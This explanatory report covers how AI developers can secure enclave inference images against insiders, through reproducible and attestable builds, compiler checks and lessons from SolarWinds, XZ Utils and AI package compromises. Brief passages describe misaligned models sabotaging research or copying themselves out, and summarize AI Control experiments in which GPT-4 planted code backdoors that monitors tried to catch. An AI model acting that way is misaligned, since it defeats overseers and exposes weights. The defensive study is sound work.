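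Another remedy is to divide the program and keep most of it away from the secrets. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system for small devices that keeps the neural-network library out of the trusted part, which cut the trusted code from 34,865 lines to 1,523. The trusted code did not change when its designers swapped in a different library, so updating the library would not require a new review of the trusted code.

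Large GPU servers are harder to divide because the calculation needs the weights. Engineers could still separate the code that runs the model from the code that handles communication. The inference engine would run with no network connection, and a small program would pass its answers out and limit their volume. A malicious insider could make the engine hide pieces of the weights in those answers, but with the limit in place, moving terabytes that way would take a very long time. The MICA extension described earlier would let an attestation include these restrictions.

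### Proofs about code

Dividing a system into components helps only if they stay isolated from each other. The best evidence of such isolation is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, it has 10,000 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code matches its specification. Further proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, one component can't change another's data or obtain information about it without permission.

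Engineers at Boeing used seL4 to rebuild the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter. They left an ordinary copy of Linux to run the camera and put the communication and encryption code in separate compartments. Professional attackers then received all the source code and full control of the Linux part, but could not break out of it. This is encouraging for an AI developer because the attackers started with roughly what an insider would have after slipping malicious code into one component.

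The same article explains why the method wouldn't transfer easily to inference. The method works when isolation between components guarantees the desired property, perhaps with help from a few small trusted components. It helps less when the property depends on too many trusted components, or on ones that are too large. An inference engine with GPU drivers is large and constantly handles the secret. The proofs also don't cover timing channels, through which a component leaks information by how long its operations take.

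More recent work applies proof to attestation itself. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026), in *Cerisier*, built the first logic for reasoning about trusted, untrusted and attested code in one system. In their opening example, a client asks untrusted code to run a calculation, the untrusted code starts an enclave, and the enclave returns a signed result. The proof has three parts:

1. The enclave's code, which its hash identifies, signs only correct results.
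2. The client's code accepts only results signed by that enclave.
3. A general theorem about arbitrary code guarantees that the program in the middle cannot forge such a result, whatever it does.

A computer checked all of this and two more examples, but for a simplified model of a processor rather than any chip that AI companies buy.

Proving that code meets a specification has an advantage over reviewing the code when the programmer may be dishonest. The proof holds no matter who wrote the code, so a reviewer needs to read only the specification, which can be much shorter. An insider might then try to weaken the specification or put the leak somewhere it doesn't cover. For instance, a rule that the enclave may send out only answers would not stop the code from hiding weights inside an answer.

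### Harmful combinations of approved operations

Reviewers usually approve code piece by piece, but an attacker can combine harmless pieces to do harm. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, calls this a composition attack. A model's calculation consists of many small GPU programs, each doing a simple job such as multiplying matrices or moving data, and the main processor chooses their order. An attacker who controls that processor can run approved programs in an order that extracts the weights, so signing the individual programs does not help. According to the draft, current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

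With task-sequence verification, firmware on the chip runs operations only in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this and also keeps the main processor outside the trusted computing base. If a commercial chip worked the same way, the Linux kernel and most of the inference server would no longer have to be trusted. That would help reviewers more than any amount of trimming the code.

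The other approach uses fused kernels, which are GPU programs that each combine many operations (they are unrelated to the Linux kernel). This leaves an attacker fewer programs to rearrange, and the developer verifies that those programs cannot leak data, individually or in combination. A company could do this without waiting for a chip maker, though Thiergart and colleagues expect the software to become more complex. Engineers would presumably have to repeat the verification whenever they changed the model's architecture or tuned a program for speed.

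Both approaches assume that the host is hostile and that the approved list is sound. An insider who helps write the list could include a sequence that leaks, but it would be far harder to hide because the list is much shorter than the software that would otherwise choose the sequences.

### Models as authors and reviewers

By 2026 AI models were writing much of the code at the leading developers, and they were also finding many security flaws. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* credits AI with strengthening the kernel's security tools and improving the rate of review for Arm processors. Many copies of a model can read ten million lines in parallel, which removes the limit that made the earlier calculation so discouraging.

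People must then check what the models flag. If a model raises one false alarm per 10,000 lines, a full reading of the stack would produce 1,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to find the one planted flaw among them. At half an hour each, this would take one person about three months. That is much less than 12.5 years, but it helps only if the model does flag the flaw.

Tests with planted flaws give mixed results on whether review would catch them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had people insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI's specially trained models caught more of the bugs than human contractors paid to review the code, but the models also reported problems that did not exist.

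Compiled programs are harder to check than source code. In early 2026, the software company Quesma hid backdoors in compiled programs and tested whether AI models could find them (*We hid backdoors in ~40MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra to find them*). The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 percent of the backdoors, and most models often flagged clean programs. Much stronger models have come out since, so today's rate is probably higher. Even 49 percent would be a real improvement at companies where no person examines the compiled program.

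Enclave code may be written by a model, so the insider may be a model too. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat. Their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat, although they expect defenses against nation-states to address much of it. A human insider can also ask a model for a subtly flawed change and later blame the model. Unless the company keeps the prompts, the source history will not show that the engineer asked for the flaw.

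A second model is less useful as a reviewer if it is a copy of the model that wrote the code, since the two may share blind spots or cooperate. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested ways around this. GPT-4 wrote solutions to programming problems, some with deliberate backdoors that the tests did not catch. GPT-3.5, a weaker but more trusted model, picked out suspicious solutions for people to review in their limited time. A second copy of GPT-4 was also tried as the reviewer, with safeguards against collusion. The better procedures let through substantially fewer backdoors than simple alternatives did. However, the programs were short exercises, and any error that the tests missed counted as a backdoor. A leak in an inference server can depend on how several large components interact, which gives whoever writes it many more places to hide it.

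## SolarWinds, XZ Utils and the compiler problem

Anyone who controls the build pipeline, which turns source code into the finished image, can add code that no reviewer sees. Attackers did this to the software company SolarWinds through a build server, and to the compression library XZ Utils through a release archive. Tampering with the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, can also compromise a build that is otherwise sound.

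### SolarWinds: a clean repository and a tampered product

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that IT departments use to monitor their networks. In 2020 intruders added a backdoor to Orion's updates, which the company then signed and shipped. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* reports that the White House blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and that Russia denied involvement.

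The SolarWinds intruders attacked the company's automated build system, and SolarWinds announced in May 2021 that they had never modified its source code repository. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that investigated the attack, describes a program that monitored the build server for Orion builds. When one began, the program replaced a single source file with an altered copy. It restored the original afterwards, so a developer who later opened the file would have seen the code that reviewers had approved. The attackers also made sure the altered file caused no errors or warnings, since a failed build would have made developers investigate.

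The attackers had been in SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months when, in autumn 2019, they added harmless code to a release to test whether altered code would reach customers. In February 2020 they added the real backdoor, which went into releases from March to June, and then they removed their code from the company's systems. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the company learned of the attack from an outside firm on December 12, 2020.

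Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the tampered updates. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of network records that the attackers had gone on to hack fewer than 100 of them. CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* gives the White House count as about 100 private organizations and nine federal agencies. Some customers were safe because they had never installed the update. Others had installed it on servers without internet access, so the backdoor couldn't contact its operators. This protected them even though they didn't know the software was malicious.

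The outside firm was FireEye, a security company that used Orion. Its security team noticed that an employee appeared to have registered two phones on the network, called the employee, and learned that somebody else had registered the second one. FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion, decompiled the program (turned it back into readable code) and found the backdoor.

The security firm Volexity had suspected a bad Orion update in July 2020 but thought its evidence too thin to report. According to Wired's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, Justice Department investigators named a suspicious file to SolarWinds, but the company's engineers could find no vulnerability in their code. The code in the repository was clean, so reading it more carefully would not have helped.

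SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. An outsider would have to break into all three, while an insider would need access to all three or help from colleagues who have it. Protection against insiders therefore depends on the company giving access to each environment to different people.

### XZ Utils: the attacker as maintainer

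XZ Utils compresses files and is part of many Linux systems. On some of them, the server program for remote logins also loads XZ's code, through another library. In 2024 someone used this link to plant a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on such machines without logging in. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years becoming a trusted member of the project. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024):

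- **October 2021:** Jia Tan sends the project a first, harmless patch. A second one, a month later, fixes an apparent problem with reproducible builds.
- **April to June 2022:** Two other people, probably invented, complain about slow progress and press Lasse Collin, the maintainer, to hand over the project. Collin replies that it is an unpaid hobby and mentions long-term mental health problems.
- **December 2022:** Jia Tan can now change the code directly.
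- **March 2023:** Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time. Two days later, Jia Tan arranges to receive the reports of an automated service that looks for bugs in XZ.
- **February 23 and 24, 2024:** Jia Tan adds the hidden code to the repository and publishes version 5.6.0, the first with a working backdoor.
- **March 9, 2024:** Version 5.6.1 fixes errors that the backdoor had been causing.
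- **March 28, 2024:** Andres Freund, a programmer outside the project, reports the backdoor privately. The public warning follows a day later.

Jia Tan had divided the backdoor into two parts. Most of it was in the repository, disguised as damaged compressed files for testing. The project's notes had long said that many of these test files were made by hand and had no more readable source, so nobody was likely to examine them closely. Jia Tan put the part that activated the backdoor in a build file that was only in the release archive, the source code package that Linux distributions download. Release archives normally contain a few build files that aren't in the repository, so one more raised no suspicion. Collin, writing as Larhzu on the project's website, explained that the test files are harmless without this trigger. A reviewer could have read every line of code in the repository and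 still missed the backdoor. The Arch Linux distribution responded by building XZ from the repository instead of the archive.

Freund found the backdoor by accident. The public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes remote logins that used too much processor time and errors from a memory-checking tool. In one test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund first blamed Debian's copy of XZ, then traced the fault to the project itself. By then, the tampered versions had reached mainly test releases of Linux distributions.

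Another project was about to block the attack by accident. Developers of systemd, the library that connected the login server to XZ, had begun removing unneeded dependencies to make their program smaller, and on March 5 they approved a change that ended that connection.

The SolarWinds attackers had to break in, but Jia Tan was a co-maintainer of XZ who could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Collin confirmed that Jia Tan had also created and signed both tampered archives, so a signature check would have passed. Jia Tan effectively acted as developer, reviewer, build operator and signer, which are separate jobs at a model provider. XZ is therefore a closer model than SolarWinds of an insider at an AI company, particularly one where a small team shares those jobs.

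A company has some advantages over a volunteer project because it knows its employees' real names and can have them prosecuted. But a new engineer may receive in weeks the access that Jia Tan took more than a year to earn, and doesn't need invented supporters. XZ was also public software that strangers ran on their own computers, and 33 days after the first tampered release, one of them noticed a half-second delay. Hardly anyone outside an AI company would run its enclave image, so an outsider is unlikely to discover tampering this way.

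### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, used his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), to describe a backdoor that needs neither an altered source file nor an intruder on the build server. He built up the idea in three stages.

The first stage is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Writing such a program is a well-known puzzle, and its source can include any amount of additional text, which the program also prints.

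The second stage shows that a compiler can contain information missing from its source. Most compilers for the C language are written in C. Suppose programmers want theirs to recognize `\v` as a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They have to write 11 into the compiler's source once and compile it. The new compiler can translate `\v`, so they can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself. Each later compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it, although the number no longer appears in the source.

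Thompson's third stage used the same effect to hide a backdoor. When the altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that Thompson knew. When it compiled the compiler itself, it inserted the code for both changes into the new copy. Thompson could then restore the compiler's original source. Anyone reading the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but rebuilding the compiler from that source would produce another tampered one.

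Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against untrusted code. The same trick works with any program that handles other programs, and Thompson expected it to be harder to detect at lower levels, such as processor microcode.

Thompson's backdoor was real. He sent the code to Cox, who announced its publication in *trusting trust code* (2023). According to *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi's personal notes, Thompson confirmed using the backdoor inside the company, where a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a mistake in the backdoor. In a University of Oslo thesis, Skrimstad built a similar attack on the compiler for Go, a modern programming language, so the idea is not limited to the small compilers of the 1970s.

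An insider who wants model weights would probably choose something simpler than a compiler backdoor, such as altering one build. The backdoor has to recognize its target, and may stop working when programmers rewrite the code it looks for. But it can remain after the insider has left and the company has cleaned its servers. It also weakens the protection that comes from repeating a build and comparing the results. If three teams build the same source with the same tampered compiler, they get identical results, all with the backdoor.

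### Checking one compiler with another

In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, David A. Wheeler developed a test for this kind of backdoor. The test needs a second compiler.

Call the suspect compiler A, its source code s, and the second compiler T. Write c(s, T) for the program that results when T compiles s. In the simplest case, A was built from s by an earlier copy of itself. The test then has three steps:

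1. Compile s with T, which gives X = c(s, T). X is a new compiler. It differs from A as a file, because T produces machine code in its own way, but it should behave as s describes.
2. Compile s again, this time with X, which gives Y = c(s, X).
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If A has no backdoor, A and Y should be identical, because compilers that follow the same rules produced both from the same source. If A has Thompson's backdoor, it contains instructions that do not come from s. T would not have added them to X, so X would not have added them to Y, and A and Y will differ.

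Suppose A is the widely used compiler GCC and T is an unrelated compiler that runs ten times more slowly. Nobody needs to use T for everyday work. Its output also never has to match GCC's, which Wheeler complains that people often miss. Only Y and A have to match, and T produced neither of them directly.

Wheeler formally proved the method and applied it to four compilers, including GCC and a small compiler with a planted backdoor. The dissertation also extends the method to compilers built by a different compiler, which the 2005 version did not cover.

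The proof assumes that T can compile the source and that the compiler that originally produced A always gives the same output for the same input. T doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, but it must not contain a backdoor that affects this test. The defender can choose or write T after the attack, so an attacker would have trouble preparing for it. At an AI company, this advantage disappears if the insider chooses T or runs the test, so someone outside the build team should do both.

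Passing the test shows only that the compiler matches its source, so somebody still has to read that source. Wheeler also doubts that the test can easily extend to hardware, because checking that two chips are identical is much harder than checking that two files are. GPU servers present another obstacle, because NVIDIA's compiler for GPU code is proprietary and a customer without its source cannot run the test on it.

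### Starting from 357 bytes

Another way to avoid a tampered compiler is to build a new one from almost nothing. Software distributions normally start with a set of ready-made programs, including a compiler, and use them to build everything else. The set for GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, was once about 250 megabytes. The project's *Guix Reduces Bootstrap Seed by 50%* described the set as practically impossible to audit, and the Guix developers set out to eliminate it.

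GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reports that the chain of compilers now begins with hex0, a 357-byte program about 700,000 times smaller than the previous starting point. Hex0 converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its source is a list of such pairs with comments, so a person can check the program against it byte by byte.

Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on until one of them can compile a simple form of C. That compiler builds GNU Mes, which contains a fuller C compiler. Mes builds a version of TinyCC, a small compiler, which is used to build an old version of GCC and then newer ones. The source for every step is public.

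The result is only as trustworthy as the source code used at each step, and somebody has to read all of it. The processor and operating system that run the first steps must be trustworthy too. In the first working version, a prebuilt copy of the Guile interpreter still controlled the build, so an attacker who had tampered with that copy could in principle have interfered with every step.

Bootstrapping and Wheeler's test address Thompson's attack, but neither would have prevented the SolarWinds or XZ incidents. The SolarWinds attackers gave an uncompromised compiler an altered file, and the XZ attack used an altered build script. An AI company with limited time should therefore secure its build servers and release files before its compilers.

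### Recent attacks on AI packages

Attackers have used similar methods against software that AI developers install every day. Ultralytics publishes a popular Python package for image recognition. In December 2024, attackers corrupted its build cache, a store of files that the automated build reuses, and the official build produced a package that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Users noticed unusually high processor use. Safety's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Targets Ultralytics AI Library* reports that the maintainers published a fix the next day, but it contained the same malware because it came from the same compromised build.

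The tampered packages came with genuine signed provenance, a statement of where and how a package was built (Gooding, 2024). The statement was true because the official build had produced the packages. The Python Package Index (PyPI), which distributes most public Python packages, found from the signed records that the first malicious versions had come through the project's own build process and not from a stolen password or token, so investigators knew to look in the source code and the build (PyPI, 2024).

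On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use models from many AI companies. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated build checks (Willison, 2026). Attackers had already compromised Trivy, which exposed a token that let them publish packages in LiteLLM's name. Security researchers found the malicious code only in the published packages, not in the public repository, according to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*.

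PyPI blocked the package within hours, partly through luck. The malware had a bug that crashed the computers it infected, and Trend Micro reports that people discovered it because of those crashes.

The malware collected passwords and keys, including those for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. If a policy administrator had installed it on a work computer, an attacker could have stolen the credentials needed to edit a key release policy, and might then have obtained the weights without changing the enclave's image. A company that checks only the packages inside the image would miss this danger.

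### How a tampered image passes attestation

Suppose someone who controls a build server adds code to an enclave image to leak the weights. The pipeline calculates the hash of the finished image and sends it to the policy administrator, who enters it in the key release policy. When a server later loads the image, the server's attestation contains the same hash. The KMS releases the key because the hashes match, even though both come from the tampered image.

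Hash pinning stops only changes made after the administrator records the hash, so it doesn't protect against a package like the malicious LiteLLM if it enters the image before the pipeline calculates the hash. Signer pinning wouldn't help either if the company signs whatever its build server produces, as SolarWinds did.

People discovered most of these attacks through side effects, such as a slow login, a busy processor or a crash. Nobody found one by reading the approved source code. This may be partly because backdoors without noticeable side effects remain undiscovered, and some could still be in use. But it suggests that an AI company should monitor how its programs behave as well as reviewing their source code.

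Enclaves make this kind of backdoor harder to find. Freund found the XZ backdoor by following the login program's execution with debugging tools, which an enclave blocks when debug mode is off. Engineers could run a copy of the image on an ordinary test machine, but malicious code might stay inactive there. The XZ backdoor did this to some extent, since Freund found that it seemed to detect certain debugging tools. The company can still monitor traffic leaving the enclave.

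Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend repeating the build, which is a more direct remedy provided that the second builder uses separate machines and sends the hash to the policy administrator independently. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical image, the two hashes will differ whenever the first server has added something. The second builder has to start from the source that reviewers approved, because anyone who rebuilt XZ from Jia Tan's release archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

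## The Cambridge and Linz attestable builds experiment, and reproducible builds

Repeating a build on a second machine exposes tampering only if two honest builds of the same source produce bit-for-bit identical files, and often they don't. Making a build reproducible in this way can take years of work. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and Johannes Kepler University Linz therefore tried an alternative, the attestable build, which runs in an enclave whose hardware signs a statement of the build's inputs and outputs.

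### Why two honest builds differ

Many build tools write the current time into the files they produce, so two builds started a minute apart have different hashes. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a conference talk about the Linux distribution Debian, lists timestamps first among the common causes of such differences, followed by the names of the folders where the build runs. An operating system may also list a folder's files in no fixed order, so a packaging tool may store them in a different order each time.

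Engineers can set the recorded date to a constant and sort the files, but signatures inside the program are harder to make reproducible. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025), the paper from Cambridge and Linz, gives the example of phone firmware that contains a signed start-up program. Typical signature algorithms use a fresh random number each time, so two signatures on the same code differ, and so does everything that contains them. Making the number predictable would remove the difference, but it can reveal the private key.

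A program is also reproducible only if its components are. If one library builds differently each time, the developer has to either persuade its authors to fix it or maintain a separate copy.

Enclave images are harder to reproduce because many start as Docker images, which package a program with the files it needs. Oreofe Solarin of Case Western Reserve University tried to build Docker images from 2,000 public projects. According to a summary by Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the method, only 56 percent of the 2,000 produced an image, and 2.7 percent of those images were identical when built again. Changing the build settings helped, but about 79 percent still differed. Most of these projects probably weren't aiming for reproducibility, so a company that made it a goal should do much better.

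### Debian's record

Debian has about 38,000 packages, and its developers have worked on reproducibility for more than a decade. Hugenroth and colleagues report that the share of packages that failed to build reproducibly fell from 6.1 percent in the 2017 release to 2.0 percent in the 2023 release. They suspect that the remaining packages are especially hard to fix.

The share has since risen to 2.2 percent for the 2025 release in the same series of tests by Reproducible Builds. For the next release, code-named forky, Reproducible Builds currently counts 1,256 such packages, or 3.3 percent.

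These tests deliberately vary the conditions between builds to find weaknesses. A newer service takes the packages Debian distributes and tries to rebuild each one under the conditions the original build server recorded, which is the check that would catch a tampered build server. In May 2026 Levsen reported that the service had reproduced 97.2 percent of the forky packages for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, with 512 source packages still failing.

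That month, Gevers (2026) also announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a package out of the next release if it is new and cannot be reproduced, or if it already exists and stops being reproducible. Gevers later added that maintainers can request exceptions. Levsen regards reaching 100 percent as a political decision rather than a technical one, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the last packages are the hardest to make reproducible. An AI company can avoid much of this dispute because it needs only a few dozen well-chosen packages for an enclave image and can order its own staff to fix them.

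### Rebuilding as a routine

When a rebuilder's hash doesn't match the published one, engineers can use a comparison tool such as diffoscope to find where the two files differ. The difference may be a stray timestamp or a backdoor, so someone has to examine it. One reason to remove harmless variation first is that a team that sees a mismatch every week will stop investigating.

Hugenroth and colleagues stress that reproducible builds work only when independent builders keep repeating them to check the files that people receive. Levsen counted five or six installations of the rebuilding software for Debian and one for Fedora, another large distribution. Levsen asked the audience to set up more, so that users would not have to rely on a single person's results.

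Nobody outside an AI company will rebuild its private enclave image unless the company arranges it. Staff under pressure to ship could easily skip the second build, since nothing visibly breaks without it. The company can prevent this by refusing to add an image's hash to the key release policy until a second builder has supplied the same hash.

### One attestable build, step by step

An attestable build produces a signed statement that connects the source that reviewers read to the hash of the finished program:

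1. A control program on an ordinary server starts a new enclave from a public image, which the hardware measures.
2. A small program in the enclave, the Enclave Client, starts a sandbox, a compartment for code that nobody trusts.
3. A build runner in the sandbox downloads the source and the build instructions, hashes them, and passes the hash to the Enclave Client. The Enclave Client accepts only one source hash per build.
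4. The project's own build scripts run in the sandbox.
5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished program.
6. The Enclave Client obtains an attestation that covers the enclave's measurement, the source hash and the program hash.
7. The control program publishes the attestation in a transparency log, and the enclave shuts down.

The enclave protects the build from the host, but the build also runs the project's own scripts. Without the sandbox, a malicious script could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of harmless source code. The hardware would then sign the false claim, because it measures the image only at launch. A developer at an AI company may be able to change build scripts without access to the build server, so the sandbox blocks a realistic insider attack. The program's hash needs less protection, because anyone who receives the program can hash it and compare.

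Commercial versions are appearing. Arko and Asad (2026) describe Kettle, an open-source tool from their company, Confidential.ai, that builds software in enclaves on AMD and Intel processors. The tool has no inner sandbox yet, though they plan to add one, so a hostile build script could probably still interfere with Kettle's record of the build.

### What the team built, and how long it took

The Cambridge and Linz prototype has under 5,000 lines of code and runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It works with GitHub's build service, and a project typically has to change fewer than ten lines of its build configuration to use it.

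The team chose difficult programs to test attestable builds. Five were Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible, including the text editor NeoVim. Two were large projects, the Linux kernel and the compiler Clang, which developers would need to build a trustworthy enclave image. The other four included XZ Utils. All eleven built without changes to their source code.

| | Ordinary server | Enclave | Enclave with hardened sandbox |
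|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVim | 185 seconds | 167 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Clang | 54 minutes | 63 minutes | 79 minutes |
| All 11 programs | 1 hour 22 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |

Starting each enclave took another 42 seconds on average. A company could hide this delay by keeping a few enclaves running in readiness.

The totals correspond to an overhead of 14 percent with the standard sandbox and 62 percent with the hardened one, gVisor, which intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system. The paper's summary gives the hardened sandbox's overhead as up to 68 percent, roughly the increase for NeoVim. NeoVim built faster with the standard sandbox than on the ordinary server, and the team thinks this is because an enclave keeps all its files in memory. They ran each combination only three times, so small differences mean little.

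The extra build time might annoy a company that builds its software hundreds of times a day. But an AI company may as well use the hardened sandbox for an inference loader that changes a few times a year, because an extra hour is trivial compared with the time people need to read the changes.

### What the formal proof covers

Hugenroth and colleagues also checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They described the messages that the parties exchange and let an imaginary attacker intercept and alter anything on the network. Tamarin then looked for four kinds of attack:

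- changing the source code during the build
- replacing the finished program or a library it uses
- changing the enclave's image
- passing off a fake source repository as the real one

For each kind, Tamarin found a successful attack when the model left out the relevant check, and none when the model included it.

The proof is about the protocol, so it doesn't show that the prototype's code follows the protocol or that nothing can escape from the sandbox. It also assumes that the enclave hardware works and that the log can be trusted. In practice, much depends on the person who receives the build. A policy administrator who enters a new measurement without checking the build's attestation is in the same position as the careless recipient, for whom Tamarin found attacks.

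No build method can detect malicious source code. If a developer hides a leak in the code and a reviewer approves it, the enclave will still build the leaking program and sign an accurate statement of where it came from. Build checks would, however, have caught the SolarWinds attackers' switched file, and they would have forced the XZ attacker to put the missing trigger in the public repository, where somebody might have read it.

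### One honest rebuilder or one honest chip maker

| | Reproducible build | Attestable build | Reproducible build in several makers' enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the recipient must trust | At least one rebuilder and that rebuilder's machine | The chip maker, and whoever vouches for the build enclave's image | At least one of the chip makers, and whoever vouches for the images |
| Work for the developer | Remove every cause of variation and keep new ones out | Small changes to the build setup | The same as for a reproducible build |
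| How to check the result | Build it again | Check a signature and compare hashes | Check several signatures and compare hashes |

Anyone can check a reproducible build by rebuilding the program, so a suspicious recipient can do it themselves. An attestable build requires trust in one of a few chip makers, whose processors outsiders cannot properly inspect. But an attestation takes almost no time to check, and it works for programs like NeoVim that no one has managed to build identically.

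The third column shows Hugenroth and colleagues' proposal for combining the methods. Three enclaves, on chips from different makers such as Intel, AMD and Arm, each run the same reproducible build. If the three results match, a backdoor in one maker's chips, or even in two makers', can't have altered the program, so the recipient doesn't have to decide which maker to trust. The attestations also show what machines the rebuilders use. Users can't see this in ordinary rebuilding, where two rebuilders might share the same flawed firmware.

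Matching results would still not reveal a backdoor like Thompson's if all three images contained the same tampered compiler. The combination also requires making the build reproducible, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary.

Attestable builds need the hardware to run code correctly but, unlike most other uses of enclaves, don't need it to keep secrets. Many of the known attacks that read an enclave's memory therefore don't affect them. An attacker has to interfere while the build is running. If researchers later find a flaw in the chip, the developer can withdraw the affected programs and rebuild them, but that is too late if a tampered enclave image has already leaked the weights.

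### Using an enclave to vouch for enclave code

The enclave that builds the software also runs an image, which someone has to build. If a second enclave builds it, the same problem arises for that enclave's image. An insider who controlled the first image in the chain could include a compiler that adds a leak to everything it builds, and all the later attestations would still be genuine.

Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image reproducible and building it from as little existing code as possible, much like the 357-byte starting program described earlier. They left this for future work. Their own image is about 1.5 gigabytes, partly because it contains the compilers.

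Arko and Asad have done much of what the earlier team postponed. Each release of Kettle and the image it runs in are reproducible, so anyone can rebuild the image and calculate its expected measurement. The image doesn't depend on the project a customer wants to build, so people need to do the hard, reproducible build only once for each release of Kettle and can use attested builds for everything else.

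Two weaknesses remain for an AI company. Kettle's users keep a list of the build images they accept, and an employee who can edit that list without anyone else's approval can add a malicious image, much as a policy administrator can approve a malicious inference image. And if the build server and the inference servers use the same type of chip, one flaw in it could undermine both. The company could reduce this risk by building the code on one maker's chips and running the model on another's.

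### Standards for builds

A widely used scale for build security is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), from the Linux Foundation. Its build levels run as follows:

- **Level 1:** The developer supplies provenance, a record of how the program was built. Anyone could forge it, so it mainly catches mistakes.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build.
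- **Level 3:** The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from build scripts, which protects against tampering during the build.

Even at Level 3, the recipient has to trust whoever runs the build service. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest adding a Level 4 for reproducible and attestable builds, which would give the recipient evidence instead of requiring that trust. For insider risk, the step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most, because the insider could be an administrator of the build service.

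Pattern Labs and Anthropic give three ways to make sure that an enclave program matches its source:

1. **Reproduce the build.** Compiling the program, packing it into a container and turning the container into an enclave image are separate steps, and each has to be reproducible.
2. **Analyze the finished program.** Tools such as BinDiff compare two compiled programs and show where they differ.
3. **Use a program that an outside party has built and checked.** A separate company or open-source project owns the enclave program and publishes evidence for it, obtained in one of the other two ways.

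The second route is the weakest against someone trying to hide something. In Quesma's test, the best AI model missed about half of the backdoors. The third route takes the build away from the developer's staff, but the developer then depends on the outside party's staff and has to confirm that the published evidence is real. Attestable builds would be a fourth route.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025), published in August of that year, sets out rules for software that runs in enclaves. It separates what developers must do from what they should do:

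| Subject | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Build tools | Use recommended settings and current versions | Must |
| Outside libraries | Vet them strictly, and scan them for known flaws for as long as they are in use | Must |
| Enclave contents | Include only the code that the enclave needs | Must |
| Encryption keys | Release them only to properly authorized enclaves | Must |
| Settings that affect security | Include them in the attestation | Must |
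| Old, vulnerable versions | Phase them out promptly | Must |
| Compilation | Isolate it strongly and check its integrity | Should |
| Build machine | Check it for tampering before a build, and protect it with an enclave or similar technology | Should |
| Build record | Document the inputs and outputs, and authenticate the record | Should |
| Reproducibility | Make the build reproducible | Should |

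Nearly every measure that would stop or catch a dishonest build operator is a "should". A company could meet every "must" in the table with a single build server run by one person. A stricter rule might have been unrealistic, since the Docker results suggest that most developers would fail it.

The Confidential Computing Consortium tells developers without a reproducible build to use other controls, such as signing and timestamping what they build. These protect against an outsider who swaps the file later, but not against an insider at the build server, because the tampered file would be signed too, as happened at SolarWinds. Developers who don't build in an enclave should consider physical security or strongly separated environments, like those SolarWinds now uses.

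### When the source is secret

Frontier developers are unlikely to publish all the code that runs their models, so they can't count on volunteers to rebuild it. The simplest substitute is a second team inside the company that repeats each build on its own machines. Nobody should have administrator rights over both teams' machines.

An outside rebuilder, such as an auditing firm or the cloud company that already hosts the model, is more independent because its staff don't report to the insider's managers. A contract could require it to keep the code confidential. It would need the source and the build tools but never the weights. If the enclave program is a generic loader, sharing it ought to harm the developer less than sharing its training code would. But more people could then study the code for flaws and sell what they found.

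If the build isn't reproducible, the company can use an attestable build without revealing the source. In one of Kettle's modes, the company checks the build enclave's attestation and then sends the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Outsiders can later confirm that the program came from source code with a particular hash. They can't tell from the hash whether that source is safe, so Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that auditors publish signed statements vouching for the versions they have examined.

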